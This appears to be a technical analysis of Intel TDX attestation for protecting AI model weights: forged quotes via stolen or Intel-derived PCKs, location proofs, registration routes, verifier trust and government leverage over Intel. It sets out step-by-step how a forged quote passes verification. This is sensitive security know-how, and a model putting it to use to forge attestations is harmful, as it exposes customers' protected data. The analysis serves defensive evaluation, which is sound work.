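Two reports from 2026 are less directly relevant to TDX. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack does not affect Intel's processors, but it shows that stealing such a secret does not always require physical access. In March, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced that they had extracted an SGX-related key from an Intel Gemini Lake system. Intel (2026) replied that the work extended research it had already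 addressed, and that the researcher's systems lacked current mitigations and a recommended write protection. TEE.fail is harder to dismiss on such grounds because its target was fully patched.

### Why a separate verifier accepts the forged quote

Suppose the cloud company has a PCK from an UpToDate machine. It runs its own program on an ordinary server, writes a quote containing the model company's approved measurements and the cloud company's own public key, and sends the quote to Intel Trust Authority.

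Every signature from the quote back to Intel's root certificate is valid. The PCK certificate contains current version numbers, so the TCB status is UpToDate. The debug attribute is off because the cloud company wrote it that way. The cloud company can also request a fresh nonce and put the correct hash in the report data, so the quote is not a replay. Intel then issues a token showing that the quote matched the model company's policy, and the key service encrypts the model's key for the cloud company.

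A stricter policy on these claims would not help, since the cloud company can write whatever measurements the policy requires. Changing verifiers would not help either, because Microsoft's service, DCAP and Intel Trust Authority all use Intel's certificate chain to decide whether a quote is genuine, and here the chain is intact.

Secret Network (2026) presents tying the token to a TLS certificate as SecretVM's defence against impersonation. This works only when an attacker has to reuse a genuine machine's quote. An attacker with a stolen PCK can forge a new quote containing the fingerprint of its own certificate.

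The GPU check fails too, because it relies on approved software in the trust domain to collect the reports. If the trust domain does not exist, the cloud company can submit genuine reports from GPUs elsewhere, as Chuang and colleagues did.

Chuang and colleagues say that a leaked key can sign forged evidence on any processor. An attacker could therefore buy a suitable server, extract its PCK in private and use the key against a customer who rents a different server in a well-guarded data centre. Physically securing the rented server would not prevent this unless the customer also checked which machine had signed the quote.

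Two things limit how long a stolen key stays useful. Intel can revoke the PCK certificate, after which an up-to-date verifier will reject quotes signed with the key, but Intel first has to learn of the theft. The PCK also depends on the platform's patch level. After a recovery that requires new firmware, quotes signed with the old key should become OutOfDate, and the attacker would have to extract a new one. A strict limit on patch age therefore gives some protection, but only after the next recovery.

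### Intel's reply

Intel said in its announcement about TEE.fail that the research does not change its position: physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. According to the technical paper on memory protection, Intel expects its memory protection to preserve confidentiality and integrity against software attacks, and to prevent replay. Against physical attacks, it offers partial confidentiality, no protection against replay, and partial integrity only in an optional mode that stores an authentication code with each line of memory.

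"Partial" means that the encryption protects data from someone who sees each encrypted value only once, for example after stealing memory from a server, but not from someone who watches the values change. Intel suggests that developers mix random values into sensitive data. If the random values stay the same, they only give the attacker more combinations to learn. Changing them at every write protects the data better but takes more memory.

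Existing processors will probably keep this weakness as long as they are in use. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against physical attacks, also concludes that a fix requires new hardware.

Intel's position reasonably describes what the hardware can do, but it fits less well with the promise of keeping the cloud company out, because that company has physical custody of the machines. TDX and a separate verifier protect a customer against the cloud company's software and against employees who cannot touch the hardware, but not against a company willing to tamper with its own servers.

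Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company has little reason to do so, since it would lose more in reputation and future business if discovered than it could gain. The argument is persuasive for a large provider and an ordinary workload, but less so for a small host or for model weights worth far more than the hosting contract. It also barely applies to a technician who could sell the weights and would not bear the company's losses.

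### Can the customer check where a machine is?

A quote shows which software a machine loaded but not where the machine is. Since TEE.fail, some blockchain projects have begun to add location information. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches. A customer can ask for proof that the machine is in a known cloud, or accept only particular processors it knows are in a safe place.

A list of processors is the stricter method. Rezabek and colleagues explain that a TDX quote contains a platform identifier unique to the processor. A key service could compare this identifier with its list and reject a quote signed with a key from any other machine. This would work well for a company with its own servers, but a cloud customer would have to get the list from the cloud company, which could extract a key from a machine on that list.

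Rezabek and colleagues propose a proof of location called Data Center Execution Assurance:

1. The trust domain produces a TDX quote, which leads back to Intel.
2. The machine's TPM produces its own evidence, under a certificate from the cloud company.
3. The verifier checks that the measurements in the two agree. For example, RTMR1 and a group of TPM registers should both describe the kernel.
4. If they agree, the verifier concludes that both came from the same machine in the cloud company's data centre.

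The implementation runs on rented Google Cloud servers with TDX and no Google hypervisor. It also depends on Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, which measures the host's software as it starts. The mismatch in measurements makes the design unsuitable for machines with a paravisor, so it would not work on Azure as it stands. Google's 2026 tutorial describes a simpler version of the same idea, in which a quote is checked against Google's own records of its machines.

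These methods protect a customer from an outsider who pretends to run a machine in Google's data centre, but not from Google itself. Rezabek and colleagues say their design treats the data centre as trusted, because the cloud company certifies the TPM and guards the hardware. *TEE Anchor* takes a related approach, which also depends on the honesty of the organisation that vouches for the machines.

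Intel's release notes up to November 2025 don't list a location check in Intel Trust Authority. A customer who wants one has to add it to the key service. The background-check model makes this easier because the key service already has the quote.

### Where does Intel's own service run?

The physical attacks also matter for Intel Trust Authority itself, because its microservices run in SGX enclaves. The 2023 sample audit report lists the processor type as 00606A000000, which appears to be a third-generation Xeon, the generation used in the WireTap and Battering RAM studies. Intel may have changed its servers since then, but the TEE.fail attack also works against SGX on newer Xeons.

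Someone with physical access to those servers might be able to extract the token-signing key from an enclave, much as Chuang and colleagues extracted Secret Network's key. An attacker might also be able to use a forged quote to obtain protected assets for a fake microservice, because Intel releases those assets to microservices whose quotes meet its requirements. The attacker would also have to get the fake microservice into Intel's network. With the signing key, an attacker could forge tokens for every customer, and those tokens could still pass a Faithful Verification audit.

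It therefore matters who has custody of the servers. Intel's service agreement says that the infrastructure is "provided by Intel or by a third-party on behalf of Intel". This allows Intel to run the service in its own data centres or to rent space from another company, possibly one whose machines the service also checks. Intel's product page and the main page of its documentation do not name a host, and the separate addresses for Europe and the rest of the world do not identify one either.

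Intel also lists the service on Microsoft's marketplace, where Intel describes the need for a verifier that is "operationally independent from the infrastructure provider". Intel could sell the service through Microsoft without running it on Azure, but it could also run its software on rented Azure servers and still operate it independently.

If the service ran on Azure, SGX would still give an Azure customer some separation from Microsoft by keeping Microsoft's administrators from reading Intel's signing key through software. But Microsoft could interrupt the verifier, and it would have physical custody of both the machine being tested and the machine that verifies it. A customer who chose Intel to avoid relying on its cloud provider should ask Intel who operates the data centres for its region, and whether Intel would give notice before moving the service.

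## What does it mean that Intel makes the chip and runs the verifier?

Even if Intel ran all of Intel Trust Authority in its own data centres, without any cloud company's involvement, it would still be judging evidence from its own processors, using certificates and patch tables that it also issues.

| Intel's role | What depends on it | Can a customer give the job to someone else? |
|---|---|---|
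| Maker of the processor | The hardware keeps the host out and protects the measurements | Only by choosing another company's processor |
| Author and signer of the TDX module and the quoting enclave | The module isolates trust domains, and the enclave signs quotes | No, although outsiders can read the source code |
| Certifier of platform keys | Verifiers accept a quote only if its certificates lead back to Intel | No |
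| Author of the patch tables | The tables determine whether a platform is UpToDate | Partly, because a relying party can set its own rules |
| Operator of the verifier | The key service acts on the token | Yes |

A customer who uses TDX accepts the first three roles whichever verifier it picks, and only the last role is fully optional. The 2025 CENSUS study looked at what Intel could do as certifier and what changes when Intel also runs the verifier.

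### What CENSUS tested

CENSUS wanted to know whether a customer could attest a processor and a GPU together and rely on both results. It used Google's A3 machines, which combine fourth-generation Xeons with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Google's ordinary tools could not yet start a confidential machine with a GPU, so CENSUS needed a workaround to get the machines, and each took about 20 minutes to set up.

Besides verifying quotes both through Intel Trust Authority and directly with certificates from PCS, CENSUS traced which key signs which and who holds each one. Attestation mostly worked as designed, but CENSUS raised two concerns about trust:

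- Intel can derive the private half of a platform's PCK. It could therefore re-sign an altered quote, and the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS calls this malicious and unlikely.
- A customer who does not compare the token with the quote relies on Intel's service instead of the hardware, which is risky given the bug that CENSUS reported.

The study covers one cloud, one processor generation and preview machines, and Intel may have fixed the bug since. The concern about the PCK depends less on that setting, because it comes from the design of Intel's key system. Only Intel could carry out the derivation, so CENSUS could not demonstrate the concern by experiment, and Intel's own documents are the best place to check it.

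### How Intel could re-sign a quote

A company that wants an ordinary certificate usually creates a key pair and sends the certificate authority only the public key, so the authority never sees the private key. For a PCK certificate, the platform instead sends Intel either an identifier and its version numbers or an encrypted package of keys, and Intel works out the public key itself.

According to CENSUS, Intel fuses two secrets into each processor, the root provisioning key and the root seal key. It keeps a copy of the root provisioning key in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys, but keeps no copy of the root seal key. The quoting enclave derives its attestation key from the root seal key, so Intel cannot recreate the key that signs a machine's quotes.

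Intel would not need to. With the PCK, it could do this:

1. Write a quote that contains the model company's approved measurements and a public key of Intel's choosing.
2. Create a new attestation key and sign the quote with it.
3. Write a report stating that the new key belongs to the genuine quoting enclave, and sign the report with the PCK.
4. Attach the platform's real certificates.

A verifier that checked the certificate chain would accept a quote forged by Intel. An attacker who extracts a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) through a physical attack can also forge a quote that passes, but Intel could do so without physical access to the machine.

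### Do Intel's documents agree?

Intel's documents support the main point but correct one detail. CENSUS writes that only Intel can access the private PCK. According to Intel's guide to multiprocessor servers, the Provisioning Certification Enclave generates the private key on the platform. That must be right, because the enclave uses the key there to certify attestation keys.

The same guide describes how Intel gets the matching public key. Intel's registration service receives the platform's secret keys and combines them with its knowledge of the enclave's identity. In simplified form, the calculation is:

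`private PCK = derive(platform key, enclave identity, version numbers)`

`public PCK = private PCK × G`

Here G is a fixed point on the elliptic curve that this type of signature uses. Anyone with the private key can compute the public key, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public one. Intel starts from the platform key, so it would ordinarily compute the private PCK first and then the public one. Intel's guide mentions only the public key, but Intel can compute the private key for as long as it holds the platform key.

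That length of time depends on the machine. On a platform with a single processor, the PCK comes from a secret unique to that processor. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, a documentation page for a secure data analysis product, agrees with CENSUS that Intel knows each root provisioning key. It adds that Intel keeps this knowledge specifically to support remote attestation.

A server with several processors needs a key that they all share, and Intel cannot fuse it in at the factory because it does not know which processors will end up together. Intel describes the process:

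1. When the assembled server first starts, the processors' microcode generates random platform keys.
2. The microcode writes a platform manifest, which contains those keys in encrypted form and a signature from every processor.
3. The host sends the manifest to Intel's registration service.
4. Intel checks the signatures against its database of genuine processors. It also checks that it has not revoked any of them and that they are compatible.
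5. Intel decrypts the platform keys, derives the public PCK and can then issue a certificate.

A user on Intel's support forum asked why the platform keys had to be exposed to an outside service. The reply confirmed that the platform encrypts these keys with the registration service's encryption key and described two ways to register.

### The route on which Intel discards the keys

The two routes differ in what Intel does with the platform keys. In direct registration, the host first sends the manifest to the registration service, and Intel stores the keys. In indirect registration, the host sends the manifest to PCS in a request for certificates. Intel says it discards the keys as soon as it has derived the PCK, although it keeps other information about the platform.

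| Platform | Does Intel keep the secret behind the PCK? | `CachedKeys` in the PCK certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Single processor | Yes, according to CENSUS and Sharemind | Intel describes the flag only for several processors |
| Several processors, direct registration | Yes | true |
| Several processors, indirect registration | No, according to Intel | false |

CENSUS describes only secrets fused in at the factory and does not mention these routes. If Intel does what it says, CENSUS's statement that Intel can derive the PCK does not hold for a server registered indirectly. This exception could matter because TDX runs on Xeon servers, which often have more than one processor.

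The host, not the customer, chooses whether to register the platform directly or indirectly. A customer who has the quote and its certificates can tell which method the host used from the `CachedKeys` flag. After an indirect registration, the host can no longer register the same platform directly. A host that began with direct registration could reset the server's SGX settings, which makes the server generate new platform keys, and presumably register those indirectly.

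Indirect registration protects against someone who later breaks into Intel's database, because the keys are no longer there. It protects less against Intel itself, for three reasons.

Outsiders cannot confirm that Intel deleted anything. The `CachedKeys` flag is Intel's own statement in a certificate that Intel signs.

Intel also receives keys again after a host installs microcode with a higher security version. The server generates a new platform key and a new manifest, which the host has to send to Intel before it can get a certificate for the new patch level. This gives Intel another opportunity to keep a copy of the keys.

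Finally, Intel could forge a quote without an existing platform's key. Because it runs the certificate authority, it could create a new key pair, certify it as the PCK of a genuine platform and sign a quote with it. A customer could detect this only by recording the public PCK of each machine it uses and refusing any other. That would be laborious on a rented fleet, partly because the PCK changes when the host installs patches.

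CENSUS was right that Intel could produce a false quote with a valid chain. Intel could do this because it is the certifier, even though it may not be able to derive every platform's PCK.

Enclaves can encrypt data for storage with a sealing key. At least for servers with several processors, Intel says the platform key alone is not enough to decrypt that data. Someone with the platform key could therefore impersonate such a server, but would need more than that key to read what its enclaves had already stored.

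### The argument that Intel's verifier adds no new company

Every TDX customer already depends on Intel. If Intel wanted to cheat, it could hide a flaw in the processor, sign a malicious TDX module or certify a forged quote. Customers who check quotes themselves would still be exposed to all three. Using Intel as the verifier removes the cloud company's control over the token without making the customer depend on a third company, such as a security start-up.

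Intel also has good reasons not to cheat. Its processor business is worth far more than a free attestation service, and a proven false attestation would damage that business everywhere. Intel also learns of new flaws in its hardware before most outsiders, and its service apparently applies new patch tables on the early track, a year before the default.

This argument is sound as far as deliberate cheating by Intel is concerned. It is much weaker against mistakes, theft and dishonest employees, because those affect one part of a company at a time. The hosted service adds several things that can fail while Intel's processors and certificates are in perfect order:

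- a key that signs tokens
- software that checks quotes and applies policies
- staff who approve new versions of that software
- servers that hold the signing key

The token-signing key is probably more exposed than the key behind Intel's root certificate, because it has to be available whenever a customer sends a request, while a root key signs very rarely and can be kept offline. A thief who had the token-signing key could sign false tokens without a forged quote or access to any processor.

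CENSUS's bug is the best available evidence that such separate failures happen, though it does not show how often or how badly.

On a product page for SGX, Intel itself recommends the alternative, DCAP, for distributed applications that benefit from "not relying on a single point of verification". That passage is about peer-to-peer networks and similar systems, but a key service protecting a valuable model would benefit from a second verifier for much the same reason.

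### Who checks Intel's verdicts on Intel?

Another company running a verifier could also disagree with Intel. It might reject a patch level that Intel still calls UpToDate, or require proof of a machine's location because it takes physical attacks more seriously than Intel does. Intel has less reason to do either, because strict verdicts can lock customers out of machines that cloud companies bought from Intel, and those companies are among Intel's largest buyers.

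Some evidence suggests that outside verifiers act as a check on Intel. Fortanix objected to the year-long gap between patch tables before Intel released its signed list of table numbers. It had a reason to study the tables because it sells a competing product. A customer who only read Intel's tokens would have had little chance to notice the gap.

In practice, though, verifiers tend to accept Intel's tables as they are. A customer that moved from Intel Trust Authority to a cloud company's service would get an independent judgement on Intel's patches only if that company applied its own rules. The tables are also public, so researchers and competitors can criticise them whoever runs the verifier. A customer that chooses Intel therefore gives up a possible check, but it might not have had that check with another verifier either. The customer can restore part of it by writing a stricter policy.

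Faithful Verification does not fill this gap, since it relies on Intel's own DCAP software and PCS.

### Which failures are enough to release the key?

The table applies these arguments to the model company. It assumes the key service runs on the company's premises and checks the measurements, the public key, the patch status and the GPUs. In the last column, the key service requires both Intel's token and its own check of the quote to pass. In the last two columns, it gets the GPU result directly from NVIDIA.

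"Yes" means that a failure or dishonest act by that party could cause the key to be released wrongly, even if everyone else did their job. Someone would still have to exploit the failure or dishonest act, for example by presenting a forged quote.

| What fails | Cloud company's verifier | Intel's service | Own quote checking | Intel's service plus own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Yes, with a false token | Yes, but only through firmware or a physical attack | Yes, but only through firmware or a physical attack | Yes, but only through firmware or a physical attack |
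| Intel's key certification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intel's hosted service | No | Yes, with a false token | No | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes, for the GPUs | Yes, for the GPUs | Yes, for the GPUs | Yes, for the GPUs |
| Customer's quote-checking software | No | No | Yes | No |

Switching from the cloud company's verifier to Intel's means that Intel, rather than the cloud company, could issue a false token. This helps a customer who worries mainly about the cloud company, because that company has custody of the machines and would benefit most directly from cheating. A customer that checks the attestation evidence itself removes the danger of a false token altogether, but then depends on its own software.

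Choosing a different verifier doesn't change the row for Intel's key certification. It doesn't remove the reliance on NVIDIA either, because NVIDIA decides what counts as genuine GPU firmware even when Intel uses the local verifier. NVIDIA could not make the wrong trust domain pass attestation, but it could vouch for a GPU that exposes the weights after the right trust domain has decrypted them.

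Some invented numbers show why the last column is attractive. Let *e* be the chance that someone obtains a false quote through Intel's certification, *v* the chance that Intel's service wrongly approves a bad quote, and *c* the chance that the customer's own software does. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one route to a wrongful release is:

`Intel's service alone: 1 − (1 − e)(1 − v)`

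`both checks: 1 − (1 − e)(1 − v × c)`

With *e* at 0.1% and both *v* and *c* at 1%, the risk is about 1.1% with Intel's service alone and 0.11% with both checks. Almost all of that 0.11% comes from the certification that every TDX customer depends on. These figures leave out risks from the cloud company's firmware, physical attacks and the GPUs, which a second check of the quote does not reduce.

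If Intel's service and the customer both check quotes with Intel's library, one flaw could make both accept the same bad quote. A customer who wants an independent check would be better served by a different library, such as the open-source one from Google that CENSUS used to read its quotes.

The checks are simplest to combine in the background-check model, where the key service already has the quote. The key service verifies the quote's signatures and compares its measurements, debug attribute and report data with those in the token. Comparing the values without verifying the signatures would miss a verifier that had accepted a forged quote. Requiring both checks also reduces availability, because a failure in either one blocks the key.

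Wrongly releasing the key does not always expose the model company's weights. Someone who used Intel's certification to obtain the key would still need the encrypted file in the cloud company's storage. The cloud company has the file but cannot get the key without a physical attack or malicious firmware. The table does not show this benefit of keeping Intel and the cloud company separate. The benefit disappears if the two cooperate or if a third party can pressure both.

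### NVIDIA's shares in Intel

NVIDIA is also an investor in Intel. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, 경쟁사 인텔 주식 42조원어치 보유* ("NVIDIA holds 42 trillion won of shares in its rival Intel"), reports that NVIDIA agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each and completed the purchase that December. Intel is also designing processors for NVIDIA's data centre systems, with NVLink connecting them to NVIDIA's GPUs.

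NVIDIA has since reduced its holding. At the end of June 2026 it had 214.8 million shares, worth about $30 billion. By 30 September it had 161.1 million, a quarter fewer, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares, 53.7 Million Fewer Intel*. That is the latest reported figure, and NVIDIA may have bought or sold shares since.

The investment gives the two companies a common interest in selling confidential computing for AI, so a customer should not expect either to be eager to expose the other's mistakes. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has influenced Intel Trust Authority, or that Intel has influenced NVIDIA's verifier. The shareholding does not change what a composite token establishes, because neither company ever provided an independent check on the other.

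### The US government's stake

The US government is a larger shareholder. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a stake of 9.9%. The $8.9 billion came from money the government had already awarded to Intel. Of this, $3.2 billion was for a programme called Secure Enclave, which supplies secure chips to the Defense Department and does not refer to SGX enclaves.

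The government still held 433.3 million Intel shares, worth about $24 billion, in early November 2026, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026).

Intel describes the government's stake as passive. The government has no board seat and no right to information or to help run the company, and it must vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% of Intel only if Intel's share of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. None of these terms gives the government access to signing keys or a say over attestation.

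The government may have more influence over Intel than the formal terms give it. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Intel's 10% Stake Sale to US Draws Lawsuit* (2026) reported that an investor had sued Intel's chief executive and the commerce secretary over the sale. Court papers from a shareholder lawsuit have since shown how the government negotiated. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

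The shareholder alleges that Intel's board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

The notes suggest that the government can put strong pressure on Intel without using its shareholder rights, but the pressure Stan describes was about the share deal. There is no public evidence that the government has asked Intel to change a certificate, a patch verdict or a token, and it would be wrong to infer such a request from the stake.

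### Could a government force Intel to help?

A government can serve a company with a legal order without owning shares in it. Intel has its headquarters in California, so an order would most likely come from a US court or agency. Even if Intel could technically sign a false statement, the law might not let them compel it to. There appears to be no public case of a government forcing Intel to falsify an attestation.

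If such an order were lawful, its effect would depend on which of Intel's roles it was aimed at:

| What Intel might have to do | Would the customer's own quote checking detect it? |
|---|---|
| Sign a false token for one customer | Yes, if the customer obtains the quote itself |
| Hand over stored platform keys | No, because the recipient could forge a valid quote |
| Keep platform keys that it would normally discard | No |
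| Certify a new key as a genuine PCK | Only if the customer accepts specific keys that it recorded earlier |

Indirect registration helps with the second of these orders, since Intel cannot hand over keys it has deleted, but it would not help if Intel were ordered to retain the keys it receives in the next manifest.

Using Intel's European web address probably does not free a customer outside the United States from relying on a US company, because Intel operates both regional services. A customer who checks quotes in their own country no longer relies on the hosted service but still relies on Intel's certification. Moving to AMD's processors would mean relying on another US company.

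The customer has more control over where it stores the encrypted weights. If it rents machines from a US cloud company, the US government may be able to order that company to hand over the weights and Intel to provide a way to get the key. If it uses a host that the US government cannot compel, a forged quote could still release the key, but whoever received it would also need to obtain the encrypted weights.
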